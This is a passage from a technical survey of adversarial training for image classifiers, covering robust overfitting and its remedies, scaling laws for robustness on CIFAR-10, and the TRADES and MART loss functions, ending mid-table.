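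With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, temporal ensembling raised final AutoAttack accuracy from 41.84% to 49.62% and lowered final clean accuracy from 84.82% to 82.79%. At the best checkpoints it raised AutoAttack accuracy from 47.74% to 50.59%, so it improves on early stopping alone. Label smoothing, which moves the same amount of probability to the other classes for every image, reached a final AutoAttack accuracy of only 44.39%. If overconfident labels are the problem, the correction apparently has to differ from image to image. However, temporal ensembling also averages predictions over time, which may help separately.

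*Self-distillation* gets its soft labels from a teacher, usually an earlier network of the same design. A typical loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}(x',y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{T}_{\theta}(x')\,\|\,p^{T}_{\text{teacher}}(x')\big)$$

where λ sets the teacher's share and T is a *temperature* by which both networks' logits are divided before the softmax. Raising T from 1 to 2 changes the probabilities for the logits (4, 2, 0) from 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A higher temperature therefore gives more weight to what the teacher has learned about similarities between classes. In the tests of Dong and colleagues, a version that also averaged weights ended at 85.26% clean and 49.83% AutoAttack accuracy. It was slightly better than plain PGD-AT on clean images and eight points better under attack.

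### Sharp minima

Another explanation concerns whether a minimum is *sharp*, meaning the loss rises steeply when the weights change slightly, or *flat*, meaning it does not. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, moved a network's weights in random directions and plotted its loss on attacked images, generating new attacks for each changed network. Earlier studies had reused attacks on the original network, which understated the loss, and had found no clear link between sharpness and generalisation.

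In a CIFAR-10 run with a PreActResNet-18, the loss minimum stayed flat until the best checkpoint, at epoch 103, and then sharpened. Robust accuracy on training images rose from about 60% at epoch 103 to 84% at epoch 200, when robust accuracy on test images was only 43%. Across several training methods, a flatter minimum went with a smaller robust generalisation gap. The early-stopped network had the flattest minimum but not the highest test accuracy, because it had fitted the training images less well. Flatness is therefore related to the gap, but a small gap is of limited use if training accuracy is low.

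Wu and colleagues then tested whether making the minimum flatter improves robustness. Their method, *adversarial weight perturbation* (AWP), attacks the weights as well as the images. For each batch it goes as follows:

1. Use PGD to find attacked copies of the images.
2. Find a small change v to the weights that raises the average loss L on those copies.
3. Compute the gradient of L at the changed weights, then apply the resulting update to the original weights.

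The second and third steps use the rules

$$v \leftarrow \Pi_\gamma\!\left(v+\eta_2\frac{\nabla_v L(\theta+v)}{\|\nabla_v L(\theta+v)\|}\,\|\theta\|\right)$$

$$\theta \leftarrow (\theta+v)-\eta_3\nabla L(\theta+v)-v$$

where η₂ and η₃ are step sizes. The operation Π_γ shrinks v, layer by layer, until its length is at most γ times that of the layer's weights. With γ = 0.005, each layer can change by at most half a percent. One step for v is enough, and the method adds about 8% to training time.

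This favours flat minima. Suppose the loss near a minimum is ku²/2, where u is the distance from the minimum and a larger k means a narrower minimum. Moving the weights by r adds kr to the gradient. This addition is a hundred times larger when k = 100 than when k = 1, so training tends not to settle in narrow minima.

AWP raised the PreActResNet-18's best PGD-20 accuracy from 52.79% to 55.39% and its final accuracy from 44.44% to 54.73%. For a WideResNet-34-10, AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint rose from 52.60% to 54.04%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.07% to 85.57%. AWP helped less with robust self-training, which uses extra unlabelled images. AutoAttack accuracy rose by half a point in that case, and clean accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

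Random changes to the weights had almost no effect until they were at least 60% as large as the weights, and by then the network trained poorly, so the worst-case direction clearly matters. A larger γ of 0.02 gave the flattest minimum but lowered both training and test robustness, so flatter was not always better. Dong and colleagues found some independent support for a link between flatness and the robust gap. They compared four measures of complexity on networks trained with true and with random labels, and flatness with respect to the weights tracked the gap most reliably.

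### An imbalance after the learning-rate cut

Neither labels nor sharpness explains why the decline starts when it does. Wang and colleagues trained networks with the learning-rate cut at different epochs. Robust overfitting began immediately after the cut, whenever it came, and a network trained without a cut showed none by the end of training. Larger cuts, up to a factor of 20, made the overfitting steadily worse. This is good evidence that the cut triggers the decline under this kind of schedule. But the cut also produces the brief improvement that makes the best checkpoint so good, so keeping the rate constant is not necessarily better. Rice and colleagues had tried smoother schedules, but all of them still led to overfitting and produced worse best checkpoints.

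Wang and colleagues describe adversarial training as a contest between the weight updates and the attack. At a high learning rate, the updates are too coarse to fit every attacked image, and the two stay in balance. After the learning rate is cut, finer updates let the network fit small details around individual images. To check this, they saved attacked training images that a network misclassified at epoch 60 and tested later checkpoints on them. Accuracy on these images stayed below 25% without a cut, but the network classified most of them correctly after one.

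Wang and colleagues explain the harm using the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. Suppose an attack adds faint cat patterns to a training image of a dog. After the learning rate is cut, the network learns to call this image a dog, so it begins to associate those cat patterns with dogs. An attacker can then make the network mistake a test image of a cat for a dog by strengthening the image's cat patterns. If this is right, training errors that mistake dogs for cats before the cut should predict new test errors that mistake cats for dogs afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that this correlation grew after the cut and stayed near zero without one.

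Robust overfitting was worst at an attack budget of about 10/255 during training and became milder at larger budgets. The account based on one-hot labels doesn't obviously predict this, since larger attacks should make those labels even less suitable. In the account that treats training as a contest between network and attacker, a strong enough attack prevents the network from fitting the training images even after the learning rate is cut.

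One way to restrain the updates is *weight averaging*. Alongside the network in training, with weights θ, it keeps a second set of weights φ and changes them after each update:

$$\varphi \leftarrow m\,\varphi + (1-m)\,\theta$$

The averaged network is used for testing. If m is 0.9995, the influence of any one set of weights halves in about 1,400 updates, or less than four epochs at the usual batch size of 128. Averaging smooths out recent fluctuations but doesn't prevent a long decline in robustness. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, the averaged network's AutoAttack accuracy fell from 49.89% at the best checkpoint to 43.83% at the end of training.

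Their own method, ReBAT, also feeds the averaged network's predictions back into training:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x',y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x')\,\|\,f_\varphi(x')\big)$$

This works like self-distillation with a continually updated teacher. ReBAT combines it with a smaller learning-rate cut. ReBAT++ also increases the training budget after the cut, so the attack gets stronger when the updates get smaller.

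### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, propose that late training discards useful features because several classes share them. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the truck logit for a picture of a car, which a one-hot label penalises. Once the loss is low, a network can reduce it further by relying on features that belong to a single class.

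A network's last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of features. For each class i, Wei and colleagues recorded how much every feature contributed to that class's logit, averaged over attacked test images of the class. This gives a vector A_i. They then added up the similarities between classes:

$$\mathrm{CAS}=\sum_{i\ne j}\max\big(\cos(A_i,A_j),\,0\big)$$

With ten classes, this *class attribution similarity* can be at most 90. For a CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255, the similarity fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%.

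Both changes depended on the perturbation budget used in training. At 2/255, robust overfitting was weak and the similarity between classes barely differed between the two checkpoints. Above 8/255, the changes became smaller again. At 16/255, the similarity fell from 17.5 to 8.4 and robust accuracy fell by only 3.2 points, perhaps because the network had learned fewer shared features in the first place. The same loss of shared features appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet and in a vision transformer. The checkpoints differed little with self-distillation, which fits the idea that a teacher's soft labels let the network keep shared features.

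These are mostly comparisons between checkpoints, so they don't establish that losing shared features causes the decline. Both could result from memorisation. Wei and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument, based on a problem with three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. A feature that is present has mean μ and standard deviation σ. They prove that adversarial training gives shared features zero weight above a certain budget, which works out as

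$$\varepsilon_0=\tfrac12\left(\mu-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}\right)$$

They also prove that increasing the weight on shared features, up to the weight on a class's own feature, makes the correct class more likely to beat a rival under attack, but the result covers only one rival at a time. With μ = σ = 1 and a budget of 0.25, just above ε₀ = 0.218, raising the shared weight from zero to its maximum increases the chance of beating a given rival from 69% to 76%, but reduces the chance of beating both rivals, which a correct answer requires, from 69% to 63%. Dropping the shared features therefore improves accuracy under attack in this example. The model also assumes unlimited data, so it cannot reproduce a gap between training and test images. Support for the explanation therefore has to come from the experiments.

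### How the remedies compare

Wang and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each remedy for 200 epochs and chose the best checkpoint by PGD-20 accuracy on validation images. The "best" columns show the results with early stopping.

| Training | Clean, best (%) | Clean, final (%) | AutoAttack, best (%) | AutoAttack, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 81.61 | 84.67 | 47.51 | 42.31 |
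| Weight averaging | 83.50 | 84.94 | 49.89 | 43.83 |
| Self-distillation with weight averaging | 84.06 | 84.48 | 49.82 | 49.37 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.04 | 82.59 | 50.12 | 49.09 |
| AWP | 81.11 | 80.62 | 50.09 | 49.85 |
| ReBAT | 81.86 | 81.91 | 51.13 | 51.22 |
| ReBAT++ | 78.71 | 78.85 | 51.49 | 51.39 |

All the remedies except weight averaging on its own nearly eliminate the late decline, but they add only about two to four points of AutoAttack accuracy over early-stopped PGD-AT. Self-distillation also raises clean accuracy, while ReBAT++ lowers it by almost three points. The choice is similar with the larger WideResNet-34-10, where self-distillation ends at 88.21% clean and 53.55% AutoAttack accuracy, and ReBAT at 85.52% and 54.80%. ReBAT's lead deserves some caution because it comes from its own developers' experiments.

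The remedies also overlap too much to single out one explanation. For example, soft labels can flatten the minimum. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) found that its form of self-distillation led to a flatter minimum than plain adversarial training did on CIFAR-10. Soft labels and a flatter minimum both make it harder for the network to fit each attacked training image exactly, and so does a smaller learning-rate cut.

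*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) gives more recent figures for 21 training methods, compared without extra data. Pan and Yao averaged three runs of 100 epochs and selected checkpoints on validation images. They used ResNet-18 for CIFAR and PreActResNet-18 for Tiny-ImageNet.

| Data set | PGD-AT, clean (%) | PGD-AT, AutoAttack (%) | With weight averaging, clean (%) | With weight averaging, AutoAttack (%) |
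|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 85.35 | 44.33 | 82.36 | 50.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.11 | 21.44 | 57.62 | 26.90 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 51.37 | 17.04 | 48.07 | 19.77 |

Weight averaging added at most about 4% to training time and gave PGD-AT the highest AutoAttack accuracy of any method on both CIFAR data sets. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET, which uses one-step attacks, was slightly ahead at 19.88% and took 40% of the time. One-step training carries a separate risk, *catastrophic overfitting*, in which robust accuracy suddenly falls to almost zero. Wei and colleagues found that their similarity measure fell to 2.1 after such a collapse.

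The 5.5-point gain on CIFAR-100 probably overstates what weight averaging adds to a network stopped at the right point in training. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, averaging raised the best checkpoint's AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only one point, from 24.84% to 25.83%, and its clean accuracy from 55.94% to 57.26%. Pan and Yao's plain PGD-AT results look more like those of an overfitted network, with high clean accuracy and low robust accuracy. They used a smooth learning-rate schedule, which Rice and colleagues had found leads to worse best checkpoints. According to the benchmark's description, every method used weight averaging and label smoothing, but PGD-AT appears both with and without averaging, so the two versions may differ in more than the averaging.

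## Experiments that vary network size, data and compute

In most experiments, larger networks do better, and very small ones may learn nothing. This might seem surprising if networks become less robust by fitting attacked training images too closely, since larger networks can fit those images more closely.

### Small and wide networks

Mądry and colleagues repeatedly doubled the size of a small MNIST network that started with two convolutional layers, of two and four filters, and a hidden layer of 64 units. At a perturbation budget of 0.3, small networks that could learn the digits in ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained against PGD.

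The training loss explains this collapse. A network that gives each of the ten digits the same probability has a cross-entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 on every image, and no attack can raise it. Suppose a small network could give the correct digit a probability of 0.9 on clean images but only 0.05 under attack. Its clean loss would be 0.11, but its attacked loss would be 3.0. PGD-AT minimises only the attacked loss, which is lower when the network gives every digit the same probability.

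On CIFAR-10, they compared a ResNet with a version ten times as wide.

| CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | Original width | Ten times wider |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ordinary training (%) | 92.7 | 95.2 |
| Clean accuracy, PGD-AT (%) | 79.4 | 87.3 |
| Clean accuracy lost to PGD-AT (points) | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| Accuracy under PGD, PGD-AT (%) | 43.7 | 45.8 |
| Loss on attacked training images, PGD-AT | 1.11 | 0.0218 |

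The extra width reduced the loss of clean accuracy by 5.4 points but added only 2.1 points of robust accuracy. It also let the network fit the attacked training set almost perfectly, with an average loss of 0.0218. A misclassified image has a cross-entropy of at least ln 2 = 0.69, because the correct class has a probability of at most one half, so the wide network misclassified at most about 3% of the attacked training images. Its test accuracy under the seven-step attack used in training was 50.0%, so its robust generalisation gap was at least about 47 points.

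### Whether large networks lack capacity

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, argue that even networks large enough to memorise clean images often lack the capacity for adversarial training. They trained several networks, including ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with PGD-AT for 100 epochs, cutting the learning rate at epochs 30 and 60. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, the networks still made errors on attacked training images, and adding many more parameters reduced these errors only slightly. The errors were more common at larger budgets, and at 16/255 a ResNet-18 did not even fit all the clean training images.

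A robust network has to keep its output steady across a neighbourhood of each image. This takes extra capacity when neighbourhoods from different classes lie so close together that the decision boundary has to bend between them. Some researchers instead attribute the need for capacity to the neighbourhood's volume, which grows exponentially with the number of pixels. Volume is a poor measure of difficulty, though, because a linear classifier can give the same answer throughout a large neighbourhood with very few weights.

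Other networks did fit the attacked images at about the same budget. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues did so, and the PGD-AT network of Yang and colleagues correctly classified about 93% of them. Training length and the learning-rate schedule account for much of the difference. In the run that Wu, Xia and Wang studied, robust training accuracy kept rising for nearly a hundred epochs after the first learning-rate cut, whereas the networks of Zhang and colleagues trained for only 70 epochs after theirs. The larger budget explains the worse fit at 16/255, but budget size doesn't explain why results differ at 8/255.

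The remaining training error therefore reflects how much the networks learned in 100 epochs, not the limit of what they could represent. Zhang and colleagues say that many more parameters or long enough training could bring the error close to zero.

Nor would a closer fit necessarily help on new images. In their own experiments, a WideResNet-32-10 trained with PGD-AT had 51.96% accuracy under PGD-20 at its best checkpoint but 46.73% at the last one. The network may still be too small to represent a function that is robust on new images, which is the kind of shortage that the theory of expressive power describes. Training error cannot reveal that shortage. (Zhang and colleagues conclude that hard data points should get more weight, a remedy that a later section examines.)

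### Width and clean loss in simple networks

Yin and Ruan, in *Boosting Adversarial Training via Fisher-Rao Norm-based Regularization*, studied one-layer networks with 50 to 5,000 hidden units. They measured how much adversarial training increased the clean test loss compared with ordinary training of the same network.

To explain the difference, they took the largest gap between the correct class's logit and any other logit for each clean training image. Let g_C be the average of these gaps over correctly classified images and g_M the average over misclassified ones. Their measure is

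$$\Gamma = \frac{g_C - g_M}{g_M}$$

As width increased, the ratio g_M/g_C fell from about 0.73 to 0.55, so Γ rose from roughly 0.4 to 0.8. A higher Γ generally went with a smaller increase in clean loss after 1,000 epochs, but with a larger increase after ten. Wider networks may therefore lose less clean performance only if they are trained for long enough, which would fit the CIFAR-10 results above.

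In the theory behind Γ, Yin and Ruan prove upper and lower bounds on how well a class of networks can fit random noise. Increasing Γ raises the upper bound and lowers the lower bound, so the bounds don't determine whether the networks' ability to fit noise increases or decreases.

### Distillation from a robust teacher

Large networks are expensive to run, so several methods use one to train a smaller network. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DARD*, trained a ResNet-18 student with a robust ResNet-56 teacher. Their loss is

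$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\alpha\,\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S(x')\,\|\,P(x)\big)$$

where S(x′) is the student's output on the attacked copy and P(x) is the teacher's output on the clean image. The weight α balances the two terms, and τ is the temperature. The factor τ² compensates for the smaller gradients that a higher temperature produces. The first term teaches the student to classify clean images, and the second pulls its answer under attack towards the teacher's clean answer.

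| ResNet-18 training | CIFAR-10, clean (%) | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean (%) | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.33 | 46.63 | 58.59 | 20.85 |
| ARD, an earlier distillation method | 84.01 | 45.78 | 59.50 | 21.54 |
| DARD | 83.56 | 47.75 | 61.13 | 23.44 |

DARD improves both accuracies on both data sets, but the experiment is weak evidence that a larger teacher is responsible. The teacher, ResNet-56, has more layers than the student, ResNet-18, but its standard CIFAR version is much narrower. That version has about 0.85 million parameters by a layer-by-layer count, compared with the student's 11.2 million. If Zou and colleagues used it, their teacher was smaller than the student.

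A teacher the same size as the student can give similar gains. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, self-distillation with weight averaging raised both clean and AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 by more than two percentage points over early-stopped PGD-AT. The training set-ups differ, but the comparison suggests that much of the benefit of distillation comes from soft labels.

### Unlabelled and generated images

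Schmidt and colleagues' theory suggests that robustness needs more data, and extra data has produced larger gains than distillation. Robust self-training, which Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues introduced in 2019, adds real, unlabelled photographs to the training data.

Suitable photographs are limited, but a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 can produce new images indefinitely. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier researchers had used up to 50 million generated images. In 2023, Wang, Pang and colleagues reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy this way with a WideResNet-70-16 of 267 million parameters. A later change to the network's architecture raised the record only to 71.07%.

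Bartoldson and colleagues trained larger networks on more data. Most of their final runs used one real image for every seven generated ones. The table lists two of their networks alongside the robust self-training result of Raghunathan and colleagues.

| Network and extra data | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, 500,000 unlabelled photographs | 91.8 | 58.5 | 20-step gradient attack |
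| WideResNet-82-8, generated images | 93.11 | 71.59 | AutoAttack |
| WideResNet-94-16, generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 | AutoAttack |

The table doesn't show how much better generated images are than unlabelled ones, because the later networks also differ in size and training method. The difference in attacks cannot explain the later networks' higher robust accuracy, because they were tested with AutoAttack, which is generally the harder test.

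The largest network misclassified 6.3% of clean test images, and AutoAttack caused it to misclassify another 20.0%. For Wang and Liu's ResNet-18, the figures were about 17% and 36%. Ordinarily trained WideResNets reached 95.2% clean accuracy in earlier experiments, only 1.5 points above the largest network. The true gap may be larger, because ordinary training might also benefit from the extra images.

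One network trained only on generated images. It saw 300 million of them, each essentially once, and reached 93.27% clean accuracy and 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack. The generators had learned from CIFAR-10, so the information still came from real photographs. Because the network rarely saw an image twice, it had little opportunity to memorise any, and any robust generalisation gap mainly reflects differences between generated and real images.

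Image quality therefore matters, and it is usually measured by the *Fréchet inception distance* (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero if they match. The generators in the study had FIDs from 35.54 to 1.65. With the worst images, additional compute was best used mostly to enlarge the network, whereas with good images it was better to increase network size and the number of images at roughly the same rate.

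### A scaling law for CIFAR-10

Bartoldson and colleagues used more than 200 training runs to predict the effect of each resource. They varied WideResNets from 6 to 316 million parameters and data sets from 5 to 100 million generated images. Training used the TRADES loss, with ten-step attacks and a budget of 8/255. One of their fitted laws is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+F)^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+F)^{0.16}$$

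where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images and F their FID. L is the TRADES loss on the test set, which combines clean and attacked performance. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second as the data set grows. The third remains however large both become, but better images reduce it.

A separate linear fit converts the loss into robust accuracy:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

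For the largest network, N is 366 million and D is 500 million (some images appeared more than once). With an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, so the formula predicts a robust accuracy of about 73.6%. Measured accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. The match is slightly less exact than it looks, because the formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which tends to be about one point higher than under AutoAttack.

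The law measures network size only by the total number of parameters, although the fitted networks had 28 to 82 layers and widths of 4 to 16. The main fit left out runs that trained networks with fewer than 100 million parameters on more than 10 million good images, but including them changed the constants only slightly. They were left out because small networks underfitted large data sets, so limited capacity can matter when data are plentiful, even though networks of similar size can memorise the original 50,000 images.

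Training compute in floating-point operations is approximately

$$\text{compute} = 7822\,N D$$

The usual constant for language models is 6. The attack accounts for part of the difference. Ten PGD steps take as much compute as 20 forward passes, computing the clean outputs that guide the attack takes one more, and the final weight update takes about six. The total is about 27 forward passes, compared with three in ordinary training. The rest of the difference arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in the image.

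Under the law, N and D should increase at about the same rate. The law also implies that the earlier record-holding network was too large for its data. The WideResNet-82-8 had less than a third as many parameters but could train on over three times as many images with the same compute. It beat the earlier network by 0.9 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

Further gains require much more compute. Doubling both the parameters of the largest network and the number of training images would quadruple the compute but add only about 1.5 points. With unlimited size and data, predicted accuracy levels off at 84% if the FID is 1.65 and at 90% if it is zero. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that getting close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 700 million times as many as their largest run.

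This ceiling is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Another fitted law has a final term of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87% with the same conversion to accuracy. Both laws describe only one family of networks and one training method, so a better method could have a different limit.

### Whether attacked images keep their labels

The ceiling could be below 100% because some attacked images no longer show their original class. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the clean versions.

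On average, people correctly labelled about 64% of the attacked images they were shown. If they also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Human accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the clean versions, which implies that people also mislabelled about 11% to 15% of the clean versions. Those errors, which the attack didn't cause, account for three or four of the 9.5 points between 90.46% and perfect accuracy.

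Under a stricter criterion, an attacked image was valid if at least two of the four participants chose the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This made 727 images invalid, or 7.3% of the test set. For 39% of these, most participants chose the same wrong label as the network. For the rest, they could not clearly recognise any object. Without the invalid images, the network's AutoAttack accuracy would be 79.49%.

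The study is small and used attacks on only one network. Other changes within the budget might mislead people about the 7,371 images that survived, so the share of images whose appearance an attacker could change may be higher than 7.3%.

The result also qualifies the distance measurements of Yang and colleagues. Differently labelled CIFAR-10 images are much too far apart for an attacker to make them identical, but an altered horse can look like a dog without coming close to any dog image in the data set. Such cases limit robust accuracy, since a classifier that agrees with people about the altered image counts as wrong. They don't by themselves require errors on clean images. However, Bartoldson and colleagues also show a horse that people might take for a dog after the weaker ten-step attack used in training. Training on such images with their original labels could teach the network to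 ignore useful patterns.

### Other models and attacks

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared existing image models and found that a tenfold increase in parameters went with an attack success rate about 13.4 percentage points lower. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, apparently another version of the same study, reports a reduction of only about 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. These results do not test the CIFAR-10 law directly. The 13.4-point figure is an average over random changes, masks, image corruptions and style changes, and does not include AutoAttack. The models also differ in their training data and methods, so size may not be the cause of the difference.

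*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that using more compute when answering can help models that process both images and text resist strong attacks, provided that training has prepared them to use it for defence. A model that performs better on clean inputs may still perform no better under attack.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures how much adversarial training text classifiers of different sizes need to bring the success rate of the GCG attack below 10%. GCG uses gradients to choose which pieces of text to insert or replace. In a spam-detection task, the required compute grew as model size to the power of 0.55 to 0.66, depending on which model size was left out of the fit. A model ten times as large needed about four times as much compute to defend. For film reviews, the exponent was 0.35, with an uncertainty range of 0.15 to 0.54.

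Because the exponent is below 1, larger models needed less compute relative to their size to become robust in these tasks. But no model reached the target after training against a weaker attack that used random tokens.

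## Losses that balance clean and attacked examples

PGD-AT computes its loss on attacked images alone, so it rewards correct answers on clean images only indirectly. Many later losses use both clean and attacked images. Most come with an explanation of what was wrong with earlier losses, and the experiments support some of these explanations better than others.

### A weighted sum

The simplest such loss adds the two cross-entropies, with a share w for the attacked image x′:

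$$(1-w)\,\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + w\,\mathrm{CE}(x',y)$$

The loss on the attacked image has weight w and the loss on the clean image has weight 1 − w, so w = 1 gives PGD-AT and w = 0 gives ordinary training. On each image, gradient descent pushes up the correct class's logit in proportion to this weight times one minus the class's probability. If that probability is 0.70 on the clean image and 0.40 on the attacked one, the two products are 0.30(1 − w) and 0.60w. The loss has no term that compares the two outputs.

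Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested a loss of this kind on CIFAR-10. Their network reached 85.25% accuracy on clean images and 45.89% under PGD-20. Both figures were lower than those of the PGD-AT network of Mądry and colleagues (87.30% and 47.04%), so including clean images helped neither, although the two networks came from different training code.

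### TRADES

Zhang and colleagues proposed a different loss, TRADES, which they derived by splitting robust error into two parts. An input counts as a robust error if the network mislabels any point within the budget, and the clean input is one of those points. Either the network already mislabels the clean input, or it labels the clean input correctly and mislabels some other point. These cases cannot overlap, so

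$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Both parts are counts of mistakes. They change in jumps, which gives gradient descent nothing to follow, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth upper bound. Take two classes and let the sign of a score f(x) be the network's answer. Let φ be a decreasing function with φ(0) ≥ 1, such as log₂(1 + e^{−t}). If an attacker can carry x across the decision boundary to x′, the two scores have opposite signs. Their product is then at most zero, and φ of the product is at least 1. The boundary error therefore cannot exceed the average of max φ(f(x)f(x′)/λ), for any positive λ. With an existing bound for the clean error, this gives

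$$\text{robust error} - \text{lowest clean error} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(R_\varphi - R_\varphi^*\big) + \mathbb{E}\max_{x'}\varphi\!\left(\frac{f(x)f(x')}{\lambda}\right)$$

R_φ is the average clean loss, R_φ* is its lowest possible value, and ψ is an increasing function that depends on φ.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the bound is almost exact for some distributions. They also checked it on handwritten ones and threes, where the true value was about 0.6% and the bound was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher, or roughly twice as large.

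For more than two classes they extended the loss by analogy:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) + \beta \max_{x'} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big), \qquad \beta = 1/\lambda$$

The second term in their formula is a cross-entropy between the two outputs. The usual version uses KL divergence instead, which equals the cross-entropy minus the entropy of the clean output. PGD now searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean output. It has to start from a slightly noisy copy of x, because the KL divergence is at its minimum at x and its gradient there is zero.

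The first term rewards the correct label on the clean image. The second rewards agreement between the model's outputs on the clean and attacked images. It doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images.

The weight β sets how much agreement matters. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a single feature between 0 and 1, where the label switches between the classes in strips as wide as the budget. The Bayes classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always answers "yes" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer. TRADES approaches the first classifier as β goes to zero and the second as β grows.

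On CIFAR-10, they trained ResNet-18 networks with ten attack steps and different values of β:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.4 added 4.4 points of robust accuracy for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 added less than half a point. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised robust accuracy by 4.6.

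The sweep shows that β controls the trade-off, but not that the KL term beats other ways of controlling it. A WideResNet-34-10 with β = 1 reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% under PGD-20, which is better than the weighted sum on both counts. With β = 6 it reached 84.92% and 56.61%, and an attack with 1,000 steps lowered the second figure only to 56.43%. However, early-stopped PGD-AT matched this robustness in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. (A later section ranks the losses under common conditions and covers an instability in TRADES.)

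### MART

If a network already mislabels a clean image, the KL term in TRADES asks the attacked copy to agree with a wrong answer. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, argued that such images need separate treatment. Their loss, MART, is

$$-\log p_y(x') - \log\Big(1-\max_{k\ne y}p_k(x')\Big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big)\,\big(1-p_y(x)\big)$$

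The first term is the cross-entropy of PGD-AT. The second, a margin term, penalises the probability of the most likely wrong class. Suppose the correct class has a probability of 0.40 under attack. The network is wrong if the other two classes have probabilities of 0.50 and 0.10, and right if they have 0.30 each. Cross-entropy is 0.92 in both cases, but the margin term is 0.69 in the first and 0.36 in the second.

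The last term is the KL divergence from TRADES, multiplied by one minus the probability that the network gives the correct class on the clean image. The multiplier is 0.05 when that probability is 0.95, and 0.8 when it is 0.20. The term therefore puts more weight on matching the clean and attacked predictions for images that the network classifies badly. (The next section covers methods that weight whole data points by difficulty.) The other two terms use the label to push the prediction on the attacked copy towards the correct class. Unlike TRADES, MART has no cross-entropy term for the clean image.

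*Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) compared MART and TRADES using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. MART reached 78.9% clean accuracy and 49.8% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack, while TRADES reached 80.7% and 49.6%. MART's special treatment of misclassified images therefore added almost no robustness in this implementation, and its clean accuracy was lower. The two losses differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show whether the margin term or the weighting caused this result.

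### One image under each loss

A single image shows what the losses reward. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. The network gives the clean image probabilities of (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and the attacked copy (0.40, 0.50, 0.10), so the attack succeeds. With β = 6 for both TRADES and MART, the losses are

$$\text{PGD-AT} = -\ln 0.40 = 0.92$$

$$\text{TRADES} = -\ln 0.70 + 6 \times 0.208 = 0.36 + 1.25 = 1.61$$

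$$\text{MART} = -\ln 0.40 - \ln(1-0.50) + 6 \times 0.208 \times 0.30 = 0.92 + 0.69 + 0.38 = 1.98$$

The sizes of the losses are not comparable, so the table uses their gradients to show how strongly each loss pushes on the correct class's logit. A positive number means that training raises the logit.

| Loss | Value | Push on the correct logit, clean image | Push on the correct logit, attacked image |
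|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, half each | 0.64 | +0.15 | +0.30 |
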